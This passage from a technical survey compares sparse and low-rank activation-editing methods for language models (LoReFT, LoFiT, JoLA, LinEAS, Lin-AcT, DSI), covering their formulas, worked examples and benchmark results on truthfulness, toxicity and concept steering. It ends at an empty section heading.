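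LoReFT often edits only some tokens or layers, but these are chosen by the user rather than learned in training. The edit usually acts on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. For activations with 4,096 neurons, an edit of rank 8 has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 65,544 learned numbers per layer, whereas a steering vector has 4,096. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a rank of 4 or more is often enough.

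LoReFT trains far fewer parameters than LoRA usually does. On eight commonsense tasks with about 170,000 training examples, LLaMA-7B reached an average accuracy of 80.2% with LoReFT and 74.7% with LoRA. The number of trained parameters was 0.031% of the model's total for LoReFT and 0.826% for LoRA. On four sets of arithmetic problems, LoReFT did worse, scoring 42.6% against LoRA's 46.9%. The models had to write out their reasoning on these problems, and *ReFT* suggests that the edit's effect weakens as the text gets longer.

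*ReFT* treats these results as a challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time, because directions spread over many neurons were enough to control the model's behavior on many tasks. But the success of a distributed edit does not show that a sparse one would fail. Testing that requires training both kinds of edit on the same tasks.

### LoFiT: selecting heads with an L1 penalty

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) made such a comparison in *LoFiT*. Like ITI, their method adds a fixed shift to the outputs of selected attention heads, but it uses training to select the heads and find the shifts.

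In the first stage, Yin and colleagues multiply the output z of every head, entry by entry, by 1 + A, where A is a learned vector whose entries start close to zero. They minimize the cross-entropy plus λ‖A‖₁, with λ between 0.0005 and 0.005, then rank the heads by the Euclidean length of A and keep the top ones. They train with AdamW, which has no soft-thresholding step to set entries of A exactly to zero. The penalty therefore helps separate useful heads from useless ones, but heads are removed only by the ranking, and the user decides how many to keep.

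The second stage discards A and trains a new shift for each selected head on the same examples, without a penalty. This works like refitting, except that the edit changes from scaling to shifting. It also avoids shrinkage, because the final edit does not use the penalised numbers.

In the main comparison, LoFiT kept about 10% of the heads. For Llama 2 7B, that is 96 of 1,024 heads. Each head has 128 learned numbers, for a total of about 12,000, or 0.0002% of the model's parameters. The first stage trains about 131,000 multipliers, which the finished edit does not use. Within one layer, the attention block's output matrix converts the shifts into one fixed vector that is added to the residual stream. This vector normally changes every neuron there, so LoFiT is sparse in heads but not in residual-stream neurons.

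Yin and colleagues tested it on three datasets: TruthfulQA, with 326 training questions; CLUTRR, with 300 questions about family relationships in short stories; and MQuAKE, with 134 questions that require the model to reason from an invented fact. For TruthfulQA, they replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that compares true and false answers. The table shows the average of four accuracy scores, two of them from TruthfulQA.

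| Method | Learned numbers (Llama 2 7B) | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.19 million | 77.1% | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| ReFT | 2.10 million | 70.5% | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| LoFiT | 12,000 | 75.9% | 74.1% | 75.6% |

LoFiT beat ReFT on all three models and LoRA on two, with far fewer learned parameters. Yin and colleagues tuned every method on separate validation data, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On four other datasets of commonsense, reading and arithmetic questions, LoFiT averaged 1.3 points lower than LoRA on both Llama models and slightly higher than ReFT. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend more on stored knowledge, and that extra parameters help with such tasks.

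LoFiT also had few side effects. After training Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues tested it on three unrelated sets of questions. Average accuracy was 60.5% with LoFiT, 58.8% with LoRA and 56.9% with ITI, compared with 60.0% for the original model.

To test how much of this success comes from choosing the right heads, Yin and colleagues kept the second stage but varied how they selected the heads, this time using 3% of them. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, accuracy was 73.4% with LoFiT's heads, 71.9% with heads chosen by ITI's classifiers, and 69.4% with random heads, compared with about 38% for the unedited models. Trained shifts on random heads therefore gave nearly 90% of the improvement, and LoFiT's selection added the last four points.

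The choice of heads matters more for some tasks than for others. When Yin and colleagues trained shifts for TruthfulQA on heads selected for a different task, accuracy fell by as much as 10 points, and for Llama 2 13B it could be lower than with random heads. For CLUTRR, heads selected for other tasks worked about as well as those selected for CLUTRR itself. The method selected mostly the same heads with a different random seed, but the sets for two different tasks shared less than a third of their heads.

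### JoLA: gates for heads and types of edit

LoFiT requires the user to set the number of heads, and it cannot change its selection once the second stage begins. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) removes both limits with JoLA, a method that trains hard concrete gates together with the edit.

Each head has a scaling vector m, a shift a, and a separate gate for each. The edit changes the head's output z to

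z′ = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If both gates are zero, the head's output does not change. If only one is open, the edit only scales or only shifts the head. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σ [P(g_m ≠ 0) + P(g_a ≠ 0)]

with the sum running over all heads. All gates start open, and many close during training. At the end, the program drops edits whose gates have an expected value near zero and fixes the other gates at their expected values.

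Lai and colleagues report an edit size of 0.0002% of Llama 3's parameters, about the same as LoFiT's. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 16,000 numbers, enough for shifts on about 125 of its 1,024 heads. Training starts with about 262,000 numbers, because every head has two vectors of 128.

The JoLA experiments used 200 training examples for each of 26 tasks: eight on commonsense reasoning, 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question), and four on writing text. The table shows BLEU for the writing tasks.

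| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: reasoning | MMLU-Pro | BLEU | Qwen2.5 7B: reasoning | MMLU-Pro | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.7% | 40.0% | 12.6 | 78.7% | 37.2% | 14.0 |
| LoRA | 66.6% | 42.1% | 13.3 | 78.3% | 46.2% | 19.5 |
| ReFT | 66.0% | 40.9% | 12.6 | 72.7% | 47.7% | 16.0 |
| LoFiT | 56.2% | 27.8% | 11.9 | 69.9% | 43.1% | 12.3 |
| JoLA | 70.6% | 47.0% | 17.1 | 82.4% | 51.6% | 24.0 |

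JoLA has the best score in every column, but the comparison favours it. Lai and colleagues ran each of the other methods with five settings and reported the average, instead of tuning them for each task, so poor settings lower their scores. Several trained methods did worse than the unedited model, which suggests that some settings were poor. For LoFiT, they used learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005, while Yin and colleagues had trained its shifts at rates between 0.005 and 0.02. The results are good evidence that JoLA works without tuning for each task, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned LoRA or LoFiT.

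Tests that change one part of JoLA avoid this problem. On six of the tasks, Lai and colleagues found that JoLA did worse without gates or when each head had one gate for both vectors. They suggest that editing some heads disrupts the model, and that the gates prevent this. In a separate test, shifts contributed more than scaling. JoLA also did better than three other ways of selecting heads, taken from pruning research.

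Lai and colleagues criticise LoFiT for selecting heads by scaling and then editing them by shifting, since the best heads to scale may not be the best to shift. But Yin and colleagues got worse results when they also used shifts to select the heads. They trained shifts on all heads and kept the heads with the largest shifts, which gave an average accuracy of 69.9%, 3.5 points lower than selection by scaling. They suspect that scaling overfits less because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already computes. JoLA selects heads with gates, not by the size of the shifts, so this result does not show that JoLA's selection is worse.

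### Both lasso penalties in a single layer

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use still less data in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*. They train one vector Δ from ten examples and add it to the attention-head outputs of a single layer, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, a layer has 32 heads with 128 numbers each, so Δ has 4,096 entries, about 3% of the head outputs in the model. The loss contains both lasso penalties, with the heads as groups:

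average task loss + γ‖Δ‖₁ + λ Σₕ ‖Δₕ‖₂

In most of the tasks, the model has to produce a single word. The prompt might be "hello:" and the target "bonjour", and the task loss is the cross-entropy of the target. For a task about public opinion, the target is the distribution of answers that a group of people gave to a survey question, and the task loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from that distribution.

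On translation into French, the edited model gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for a LoRA adapter with 53,248 learned numbers. The scores were 62.0% and 60.6% for German, and 51.4% and 42.7% for antonyms. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their method with ReFT. The LoRA figures are also somewhat uncertain, because two other rows of the same table repeat the exact scores that another table gives for different models, which looks like a copying error.

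The sum of the vectors for the French and antonym tasks, applied to English words, produced the expected French antonym 32.4% of the time. A vector trained directly on the combined task did so 55.1% of the time.

Removing the penalties lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 50.4% on French, from 62.0% to 30.2% on German, from 51.4% to 37.1% on antonyms, and from 34.9% to 31.4% on synonyms. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, which is plausible when ten examples determine 4,096 numbers. However, both penalties shrink the vector as well as favouring zeros, so the improvement could come from keeping the entries small rather than from setting some to zero. They did not try a squared penalty, which would shrink the vector without making it sparse, and they describe the penalised vector as sparser without counting its zeros.

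## Matching the activations of wanted text

ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA need a target answer for each training prompt. For a goal such as less toxic text, it is easier to collect two unrelated sets of sentences, one toxic and one harmless. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple presented *LinEAS* (linear end-to-end activation steering), which learns from two such sets. It changes activations on the source text (here, the toxic sentences) so that their distribution nearly matches that of activations on the target text (the harmless ones). The loss compares these activations and does not score any generated words.

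### Comparing distributions one neuron at a time

LinEAS learns two numbers for each neuron, a scale ω and a shift b, and replaces the neuron's value z with

T(z) = ωz + b

Each neuron's new value depends only on its own old value, unlike in LoReFT. At strength λ, the edit replaces the old value z with (1 − λ)z + λT(z), so a strength of 0 leaves z unchanged and a strength of 1 replaces it with T(z).

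Training needs a measure of how far the source values are from the target values. LinEAS takes one value of the neuron per sentence, sorts the n source values and the n target values from lowest to highest, and averages the squared gaps between values of the same rank:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the i-th lowest source value after the edit, and vᵢ is the i-th lowest target value. W is the squared *Wasserstein distance* in one dimension. This distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement, measured here as the average squared distance that the values move. In one dimension, pairing source and target values by rank always minimizes this average.

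Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 6 on three source sentences, and 0, 1 and 2 on three target sentences. Pairing the values by rank gives gaps of 1, 1 and 4, so the average squared gap is W = (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. Pairing the source values 1 and 2 with the equal target values would leave the 6 paired with 0, and the average squared gap would be 36/3 = 12.

| Edit | Source values after the edit | W |
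|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 6 | 6 |
| best shift, z − 2 | −1, 0, 4 | 2 |
| best scale and shift, 0.357z − 0.071 | 0.29, 0.64, 2.07 | 0.07 |

The shift moves the average from 3 to the target of 1, but the edited values are still too spread out. A mean-difference method such as CAA corrects only the average. The scale pulls the values closer together.

Because the program sorts the values, the training set does not need matched pairs of source and target sentences, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite of it. The total loss is the sum of W over every edited neuron in every edited layer.

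### What separate comparisons miss

This sum can be zero even when the source and target activations are different. For example, a layer with two neurons might have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two source sentences, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two target sentences. Each neuron has the values 0 and 1 in both sets, so W is zero for both neurons, even though the sets have no activations in common. The two neurons' values are always equal on source text and always different on target text, but no term in the loss depends on that relationship.

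Later layers can make up for part of this. Suppose a neuron in the next feed-forward block adds the two values, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 and 1 on the source sentences but 0 and 0 on the target sentences, which adds (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 to the total loss. Training can remove this mismatch by scaling the neuron's output to zero, but that also silences the neuron on any other text where it was useful.

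A loss that compared whole activation vectors would detect the difference in the first layer. But 32 sentences give little information about a distribution over thousands of neurons, so estimates of such a loss are noisy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that summing the distances for individual neurons made the loss more reliable and steering more effective than using Sinkhorn divergences, which compare whole vectors.

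### Lin-AcT: fitting one layer after another

LinEAS builds on Lin-AcT, which uses the same scale and shift but no gradient descent. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, showed that a formula gives the best values for each neuron directly. Sort the source values aᵢ and the target values cᵢ, and subtract each list's average to get the deviations ãᵢ and c̃ᵢ. Then

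ω = Σ ãᵢc̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ²  and  b = (target average) − ω · (source average)

In the example, the deviations are −2, −1, 3 for the source and −1, 0, 1 for the target. This gives ω = (2 + 0 + 3)/(4 + 1 + 9) = 5/14, or 0.357, and b = 1 − 3 × 5/14, or −0.071.

The denominator measures how much the neuron varies on source text. If the neuron barely varies on the training sentences, ω can be very large. With source deviations ten times smaller, for example, ω would be 3.57, and the edit would magnify any unusual value that the neuron took on new text. As a safeguard, when the goal is to remove a behaviour, Lin-AcT edits a neuron only when its value lies within the range it took on the source sentences. In the example, a value of 6 becomes 2.07, but a value of 7 is outside that range and stays unchanged.

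Lin-AcT fits the first layer, runs the sentences through the model again with that edit in place, fits the second layer on the resulting activations, and so on. Each edit therefore takes the earlier ones into account. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this worked better than fitting every layer on the unedited model. However, the procedure cannot go back and change an early edit that causes problems in a later layer.

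Matching the spread as well as the average made little difference to toxicity. On Gemma2-2B, the share of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with shifts alone and to 0.56% with scales and shifts. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.38% with shifts alone and to 1.35% with both. So a large drop in W, like the one from 2 to 0.07 in the example, doesn't necessarily change the text visibly.

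The scale made the strength easier to set. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B towards seven concepts, such as football and clouds, Lin-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the median share of texts containing the concept was 87%. Shifts alone worked best at about 2.5, and ITI needed about 5, although its strengths for toxicity were different. An operator can therefore start Lin-AcT at full strength without searching for a good value.

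### Training all layers together

LinEAS keeps Lin-AcT's map but trains every layer's scales and shifts at the same time. The program first runs the target sentences through the unedited model and stores the activations. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the source sentences through the model with all the current edits in place.
2. In each edited layer, sort each neuron's values, compute W against the stored target values, and add up the results.
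3. Backpropagate to find the slope of this sum with respect to every ω and b, and move each of them slightly downhill.
4. If the loss includes a sparsity penalty, soft-threshold ω − 1 and b, and apply the group factor to each layer.

The neuron in the example starts at ω = 1 and b = 0, where the slopes are 18 for ω and 4 for b. A step of 0.01 times the slope gives ω = 0.82 and b = −0.04, and W drops from 6 to about 3.1. If step 4 then used a threshold of 0.05, ω would move back to 0.87 and b to exactly 0.

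With a single neuron, repeating steps 1 to 3 would give the same answer as Lin-AcT's formula. With several layers, the two methods differ because the slope for a neuron in an early layer also includes its effect on the mismatch in every later layer. Joint training can therefore result in a slightly worse match in an early layer if this improves the match in a later one.

The full penalty is

γ Σ_ℓ [λ₁(‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁) + λ_G √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖b_ℓ‖₂)]

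where d_ℓ is the number of neurons in layer ℓ, λ₁ and λ_G set the weights of the two lasso penalties, and γ scales them together. A layer's scales and its shifts form separate groups, so the edit leaves a layer alone only if training removes both groups.

This loss does not protect text that is already acceptable. If the neuron in the example already has the target values 0, 1 and 2, the fitted map changes them to −0.07, 0.29 and 0.64, which lowers their average from 1 to 0.29. LinEAS applies its edit at every token of every text, including harmless text. To reduce this problem, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains LinEAS with a strength that depends on the input and adds a penalty for changing activations on target text.

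### Toxicity with 32 examples of each kind

Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and tested it on four models. In the *LinEAS* code, training runs for 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, with all 32 source sentences in each step. This experiment used no sparsity penalty, so the edits changed practically every neuron in the layers they covered. The results are therefore evidence about the loss and joint training, but not about sparsity.

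On Gemma2-2B, the edit reduced the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.00% to 0.73%. It also slightly raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 14.79 to 15.46, and slightly lowered MMLU accuracy, from 53.03% to 52.22%.

The table shows toxicity rates on RealToxicityPrompts and then on the harder TET prompts. ITI here uses the classifier's direction, and Rodríguez and colleagues trained the LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning.

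| Method | Gemma2-2B | Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.0%, 13.4% | 3.0%, 23.1% | 4.3%, 18.6% | 3.9%, 25.2% |
| ITI | 1.2%, 7.2% | 1.9%, 18.2% | 2.8%, 15.2% | 3.0%, 20.7% |
| Lin-AcT | 1.6%, 7.8% | 1.5%, 13.9% | 2.2%, 11.1% | 2.3%, 16.0% |
| LinEAS | 0.7%, 4.0% | 1.1%, 12.7% | 2.3%, 12.1% | 1.9%, 15.4% |
| LoRA | 0.8%, 3.5% | 1.1%, 7.9% | 2.0%, 5.1% | 1.3%, 6.6% |

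These figures come from the first version of the *LinEAS* paper. The conference version appears to keep the Gemma2-2B results but change the Qwen-7B results, with LinEAS at 1.95% instead of 1.88% on RealToxicityPrompts and a wider lead over Lin-AcT.

LinEAS clearly beat Lin-AcT on Gemma2-2B, but its lead was smaller on the two Qwen models, and it did slightly worse on DeepSeek-7B. The LoRA adapter was much better on TET for three of the four models. However, its training reward came from the same classifier that measured toxicity afterwards, so it could learn to satisfy that classifier in particular. LinEAS used only the two sets of sentences.

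The table shows results for each method at the layers where editing worked best. LinEAS edited the outputs of normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, while ITI and Lin-AcT edited the outputs of the attention blocks. When all three methods edited the normalisation layers of DeepSeek-7B, Lin-AcT raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.3% to 5.6% and ITI raised it to 7.2%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.3%. This comparison is the strongest evidence for joint training, because LinEAS and Lin-AcT used the same kind of map in the same layers. When the methods edited attention outputs, LinEAS had the lowest TET toxicity on three models, but on Gemma2-2B it was worse than both other methods, and on Qwen-7B it lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 3 points.

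### How much depends on the training sentences

LinEAS's advantage over Lin-AcT largely disappears with more data. When Rodríguez and colleagues used 1,024 sentences of each kind, Lin-AcT had slightly lower TET toxicity than LinEAS on DeepSeek-7B and both Qwen models. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity was 2.7% with ITI and 3.5% with LinEAS. The first version of the paper describes LinEAS as far ahead on TET in this setting, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

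The same pattern appeared on TruthfulQA, where the source texts were questions with wrong answers and the target texts were questions with right answers. The table shows accuracy at picking the single correct option, then accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Training examples | Qwen-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 37.8%, 74.3% | 21.2%, 53.0% |
| Lin-AcT | 32 | 32.2%, 59.2% | 24.9%, 27.6% |
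| LinEAS | 32 | 40.1%, 73.9% | 24.2%, 52.1% |
| Lin-AcT | 1,024 | 42.6%, 73.8% | 25.7%, 51.4% |
| LinEAS | 1,024 | 39.6%, 73.9% | 23.8%, 52.4% |

With 32 examples, Lin-AcT made Qwen-7B less truthful and lowered Gemma2-2B's MMLU accuracy almost to chance. One likely reason is that 32 values are too few to estimate a scale reliably for every neuron, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Lin-AcT also edited all the normalisation layers in this test, while LinEAS edited only some of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training. With 1,024 examples, Lin-AcT's formula gave the most truthful models, while the extra data did not help LinEAS.

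The choice of training sentences matters as well as their number. *Steering by Influence* (2026) weights each training example according to its estimated influence, then trains LinEAS on the weighted examples. On one model, the classifier's two toxicity rates fell from 9.5% and 4.5% with ordinary LinEAS to 1.8% and 0.9% with the weighted examples. On another, they fell from 10.1% and 3.1% to 5.2% and 1.7%. MMLU accuracy stayed the same on both models. LinEAS can therefore be improved without changing its map or its loss.

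### Adding the sparsity penalty

Rodríguez and colleagues tested sparsity in a separate experiment on Qwen-7B. They raised the penalty weight γ in stages from 0 to 0.1, with three random seeds, again using 32 sentences of each kind. They measured the support as the share of neurons with a scale other than 1 or a shift other than 0.

Without the penalty, the support was close to 100%, or about 100,000 neurons. With it, the support could be reduced to about 1%, or roughly 1,000 neurons, after 1,000 training steps. Toxicity was then about as low as with the full edit, perplexity was lower, and MMLU accuracy was higher. With 1,024 sentences, a support of 1% to 5% gave similar results.

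However, the full edit had done little damage. It raised Qwen-7B's perplexity by only 0.16 and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 0.7 points, so this experiment is better evidence that most of the edit was unnecessary than that it was harmful. Part of the improvement may also come from shrinking the edit rather than from editing fewer neurons. Comparing the sparse edit with a full edit at reduced strength would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment varied only the penalty and the length of training.

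The length of training also mattered. After 100 steps, the edit reduced toxicity only mildly, especially with a strong penalty. By 10,000 steps, perplexity and MMLU accuracy had gradually worsened, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a low loss on 32 sentences to decide when to stop, and needs to check the model on other text.

### Combining two concepts

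Sparse edits might also be easier to combine. Suppose one edit halves a neuron's value and another adds 2 to it. A value of 4 stays at 4 if the halving comes first, but becomes 3 if the addition does. Either way, the second edit acts on a value unlike those it was trained on. Within a layer, two edits avoid this problem if they change different neurons. If each changed a random 1% of the neurons, only about 1% of the neurons changed by one would also be changed by the other. The real overlap is probably larger, because edits trained with a strong group penalty tended to fall in the same few layers regardless of the concept.

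Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate edits on Gemma2-2B for five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. Each edit learned from 50 sentences that contained the concept and 50 generic ones. They then applied the edits in pairs, one after the other at each neuron, and had the model write 200 continuations of "Once upon a time". A second language model judged which concepts appeared.

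| Method | Concept present, its edit alone | Each concept present, two edits | Both present, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-AcT | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.16 without penalties, 0.19 with both |

Lin-AcT was better at adding one concept but almost never produced two together. For fishing and elephants, the judge found both concepts in 2 of Lin-AcT's 200 texts, and those two texts were close to gibberish. It found both concepts in 25 of the texts from LinEAS, including a coherent story about a man who is fishing when a baby elephant comes to the river. Most of the improvement came from switching to LinEAS, which reached 0.16 without penalties. The penalties added only 0.03 and slightly weakened the edits for single concepts.

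Each concept also seems to make the other less likely to appear. If each appeared independently in 52% of texts, both would appear in about 27%, well above the 19% that LinEAS achieved.

Asking for both concepts in the prompt did nearly as well, with both appearing in 17% of texts. Gemma2-2B appears to be the base model here, without training to follow instructions, so the same request might work better with a chat model. LinEAS can also be applied to image generation. When ten people compared images in five styles, they preferred those from LinEAS 63% of the time, compared with 24% for Lin-AcT and 12% for ITI.

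## Choosing a fixed number of neurons or sites

A penalty controls the size of the support only indirectly, through a weight that researchers set by trial and error. The alternative is to set a budget. The user picks a number n, and the program looks for the best edit that changes at most n parts:

minimise loss(θ) subject to ‖θ‖₀ ≤ n

Fixing the number of neurons or sites lets researchers compare methods at the same size and, like the L0 penalty, causes no shrinkage. But the best set is hard to find. The attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B output 86,016 numbers at each token, and there are about 10²²⁷ ways to choose 64 of them. Practical methods therefore start by estimating what each neuron or site would do by itself.

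### Why ranking parts one at a time can fail

The usual first-order estimate of a neuron's effect is the slope of the model's output with respect to that neuron's activation, times the planned change in activation. If the score of the right token rises by 0.5 per unit of activation and the planned change is 4 units, the estimate is 2. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes for all neurons, while measuring each effect exactly would take a separate forward pass per neuron.

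Picking the n neurons or sites with the largest estimated effects assumes that the effects add up. Suppose neurons A and B would each raise the score by 3 alone, but both act through a later neuron that can add at most 3 to the score. Neuron C would raise the score by 2 through a separate route. With n = 2, the top two are A and B, which together raise the score by 3, whereas A and C would raise it by 5.

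Edits to different neurons can also strengthen each other's effects. In an example from Ernst and colleagues, a network copies a number x to two neurons and outputs their product, x². One edit adds δ₁ to x before the copying, and another adds δ₂ to one of the copies. Together, they increase the output by the sum of their separate gains plus δ₁δ₂. With x = 1, δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, the separate gains are 3 and 2, but the joint gain is 7.

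The first-order estimate is 2 for each edit, so the predicted joint gain is only 4. If the program applies the second edit and then recomputes the slope, the estimate for the first edit rises to 4 and the predicted total to 6. Attention also multiplies activations together, so such interactions occur in real models.

### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst and colleagues built a method on this idea of estimating, editing and estimating again. Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) learns from input–output pairs, such as English words and their French translations. It can edit any number that an attention head outputs at the last token of the prompt, before the attention block's output matrix mixes the heads. It has four steps:

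1. Average each neuron's value over 100 prompts that contain ten solved examples, and subtract its average over 100 prompts that contain none. The difference shows how the neuron changes when the model can infer the task.
2. On the prompts without examples, compute the slope of the correct token's score with respect to each neuron, using a stabilised gradient.
3. Multiply each slope by the neuron's difference and keep the n largest products. These neurons get a multiplier s of 1, and all others get 0. The edit adds s times the difference to each neuron.
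4. Refine the multipliers for up to 50 steps, changing both which neurons have a nonzero multiplier and how large each one is.

The second step needs stabilising because gradients in deep networks can be erratic, which makes them poor predictors of the effect of a large change. Ernst and colleagues change three rules in the backward pass and keep the forward pass the same. For a nonlinear function g, they replace its slope at a with the ratio g(a)/a. Where the model multiplies two activations, the usual calculation assigns credit for the full product to each activation, so Ernst and colleagues halve the credit given to each. They also treat the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant.

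An example with four neurons and a budget of two shows how the refinement swaps neurons. The current multipliers are (1, 1, 0, 0), and with this edit applied, the slopes of the score with respect to the multipliers are (−0.5, 0.2, 1.4, 0.1). A step of size 1 changes the multipliers to (0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 0.1). Keeping the two largest gives (0, 1.2, 1.4, 0), so the third neuron replaces the first, and the second neuron's multiplier increases. The program then recomputes the slopes for the new edit.

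This is the counterpart of soft-thresholding for a fixed budget. It sets everything outside the top n to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Ernst and colleagues use an algorithm called ZeroFPR, which also uses earlier steps to choose a better direction. Because the search can get stuck, they run it ten times from different starting points.

The refinement replaced a substantial share of the neurons from the initial ranking. The total size of the edits did not consistently increase or decrease, so greater strength alone does not explain why the refined edits worked better.

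### Results on twelve short-answer tasks

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks with three models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Six tasks were "abstractive", meaning that the answer is not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. The other six were "extractive" and required the model to pick the answer from the prompt, such as the fruit in a list of three words. Each test prompt contained a new input but no instructions or examples, so it gave the unedited model almost no indication of the task.

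The main comparison is with function vectors, a 2024 method that averages the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effect across several tasks, then adds the result to the residual stream. The table shows average accuracy, with function vectors applied at the best layer for each task. The function vector method doesn't fit Gemma 3, which has an extra normalisation layer after attention. "Ranking only" stops after step 3 and scales all 64 neurons by one shared factor. The full budget is the length of the residual stream, which ranges from 2,560 to 4,096 neurons.

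| Method | Abstractive: Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Extractive: Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2% | 4% | 1% | 28% | 3% | 12% |
| Function vector | 57% | 33% | – | 63% | 43% | – |
| Ranking only, 64 neurons | 66% | 53% | 72% | 73% | 65% | 74% |
| DSI, 64 neurons | 89% | 87% | 86% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| DSI, full budget | 90% | 89% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

On the abstractive tasks with Llama, DSI with 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of the candidates, scored within a point of DSI with the full budget. This is better evidence for sparsity than DSI's lead over function vectors, because DSI directly maximises the score of the correct token and function vectors do not. A dense vector trained for the same goal might also have beaten function vectors.

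Refinement helped most when the budget was small. For Llama's abstractive tasks, it added 23 points with 64 neurons but only 6 with the full budget. With 8 neurons, an earlier version of the paper reports 63% with refinement and 31% without. However, refinement also gives each neuron its own strength, while the ranking applies one factor to all of them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better neurons and how much from setting better strengths.

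The stabilised gradient was less clearly useful. For 64-neuron edits without refinement, it raised accuracy in three of the six columns and lowered it in the other three. The largest gain was 17 points, on Llama's extractive tasks.

Spreading the edit over several layers also helped mainly when the edit used few neurons. When Ernst and colleagues restricted DSI to one layer, a third of the way through the model, the edit was still effective with 64 neurons or more, but with fewer it was substantially less accurate than the distributed edit. They tested only that layer, and DSI mostly chose neurons in the middle and later layers when unrestricted, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap.

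In all of these figures, an answer counts as correct if its first token is correct. The first token of a French word may be only a few letters, so the model could still finish a different word. The 12 tasks therefore test whether an edit makes the model start the right answer, and they give little information about longer text.

### Longer answers on AxBench

For longer text, Ernst and colleagues used AxBench. They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards 500 concepts each, such as "references to musical instruments". Each concept had 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not.

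They changed the method in three ways. The activation differences now compare the two sets of responses, averaged over all their tokens. The loss is now the cross-entropy of the responses that contain the concept. The edit now applies at every token except the beginning-of-sequence token, instead of only at the end of the prompt. They used five instructions per concept to set the edit's strength and another five to compute the AxBench score.

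With a full budget of 2,304 neurons for the 2B model and 3,584 for the 9B model, DSI scored about as well as recent dense methods. Cutting the budget to 1,024 made little difference. Smaller budgets lowered the score, but DSI still matched the benchmark's dense baselines with 64 neurons. Open-ended steering thus seems to need more neurons than the short-answer tasks, where 64 came close to the maximum.

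The edits for different concepts also overlapped heavily. With a budget of 256 neurons on the 9B model, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the edits for 150 successfully steered concepts. Related concepts tended to share more neurons, but these 81 seem to serve concept steering in general. This is a problem for combining two sparse edits without interference, since almost a third of the neurons in each edit may be the same.

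### When a simple ranking works

Some rankings are useful despite interactions. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur et al., 2026) ranks whole attention heads one at a time. It uses pairs of prompts, such as one asking for prose and one asking for verse. For each head, it replaces the head's output on the prose prompt with its output on the verse prompt and measures how much more likely the verse answer becomes relative to the prose answer. It then edits the highest-ranked heads together.

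They compared this exact measurement with the first-order estimate on three goals: writing verse, refusing requests, and giving less flattering feedback. An edited response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. Averaged over three models, three ways of editing, and many strengths and numbers of heads, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by either ranking, 34% for heads chosen with ITI's classifiers, and 27% for random heads.

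So the estimate, which takes less compute, can replace exact measurement when the parts are single heads. This is consistent with the DSI results, because both rankings measure heads separately and neither accounts for interactions. The choice of heads also mattered less when the edit was trained. At least one of the rankings of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues significantly beat the alternatives in 94% of comparisons when the edit was a mean difference, but in 44% with ReFT. Similarly, in LoFiT, trained shifts on random heads gave most of the improvement.

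These success rates come from the same 50 prompts used to choose the heads. On other datasets, the best edits succeeded 40–80% of the time for refusal, 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for flattery, depending on the model. Heads that work on the prompts used to choose them can therefore be much less effective on others.

### Sparse Internal Control: three requirements

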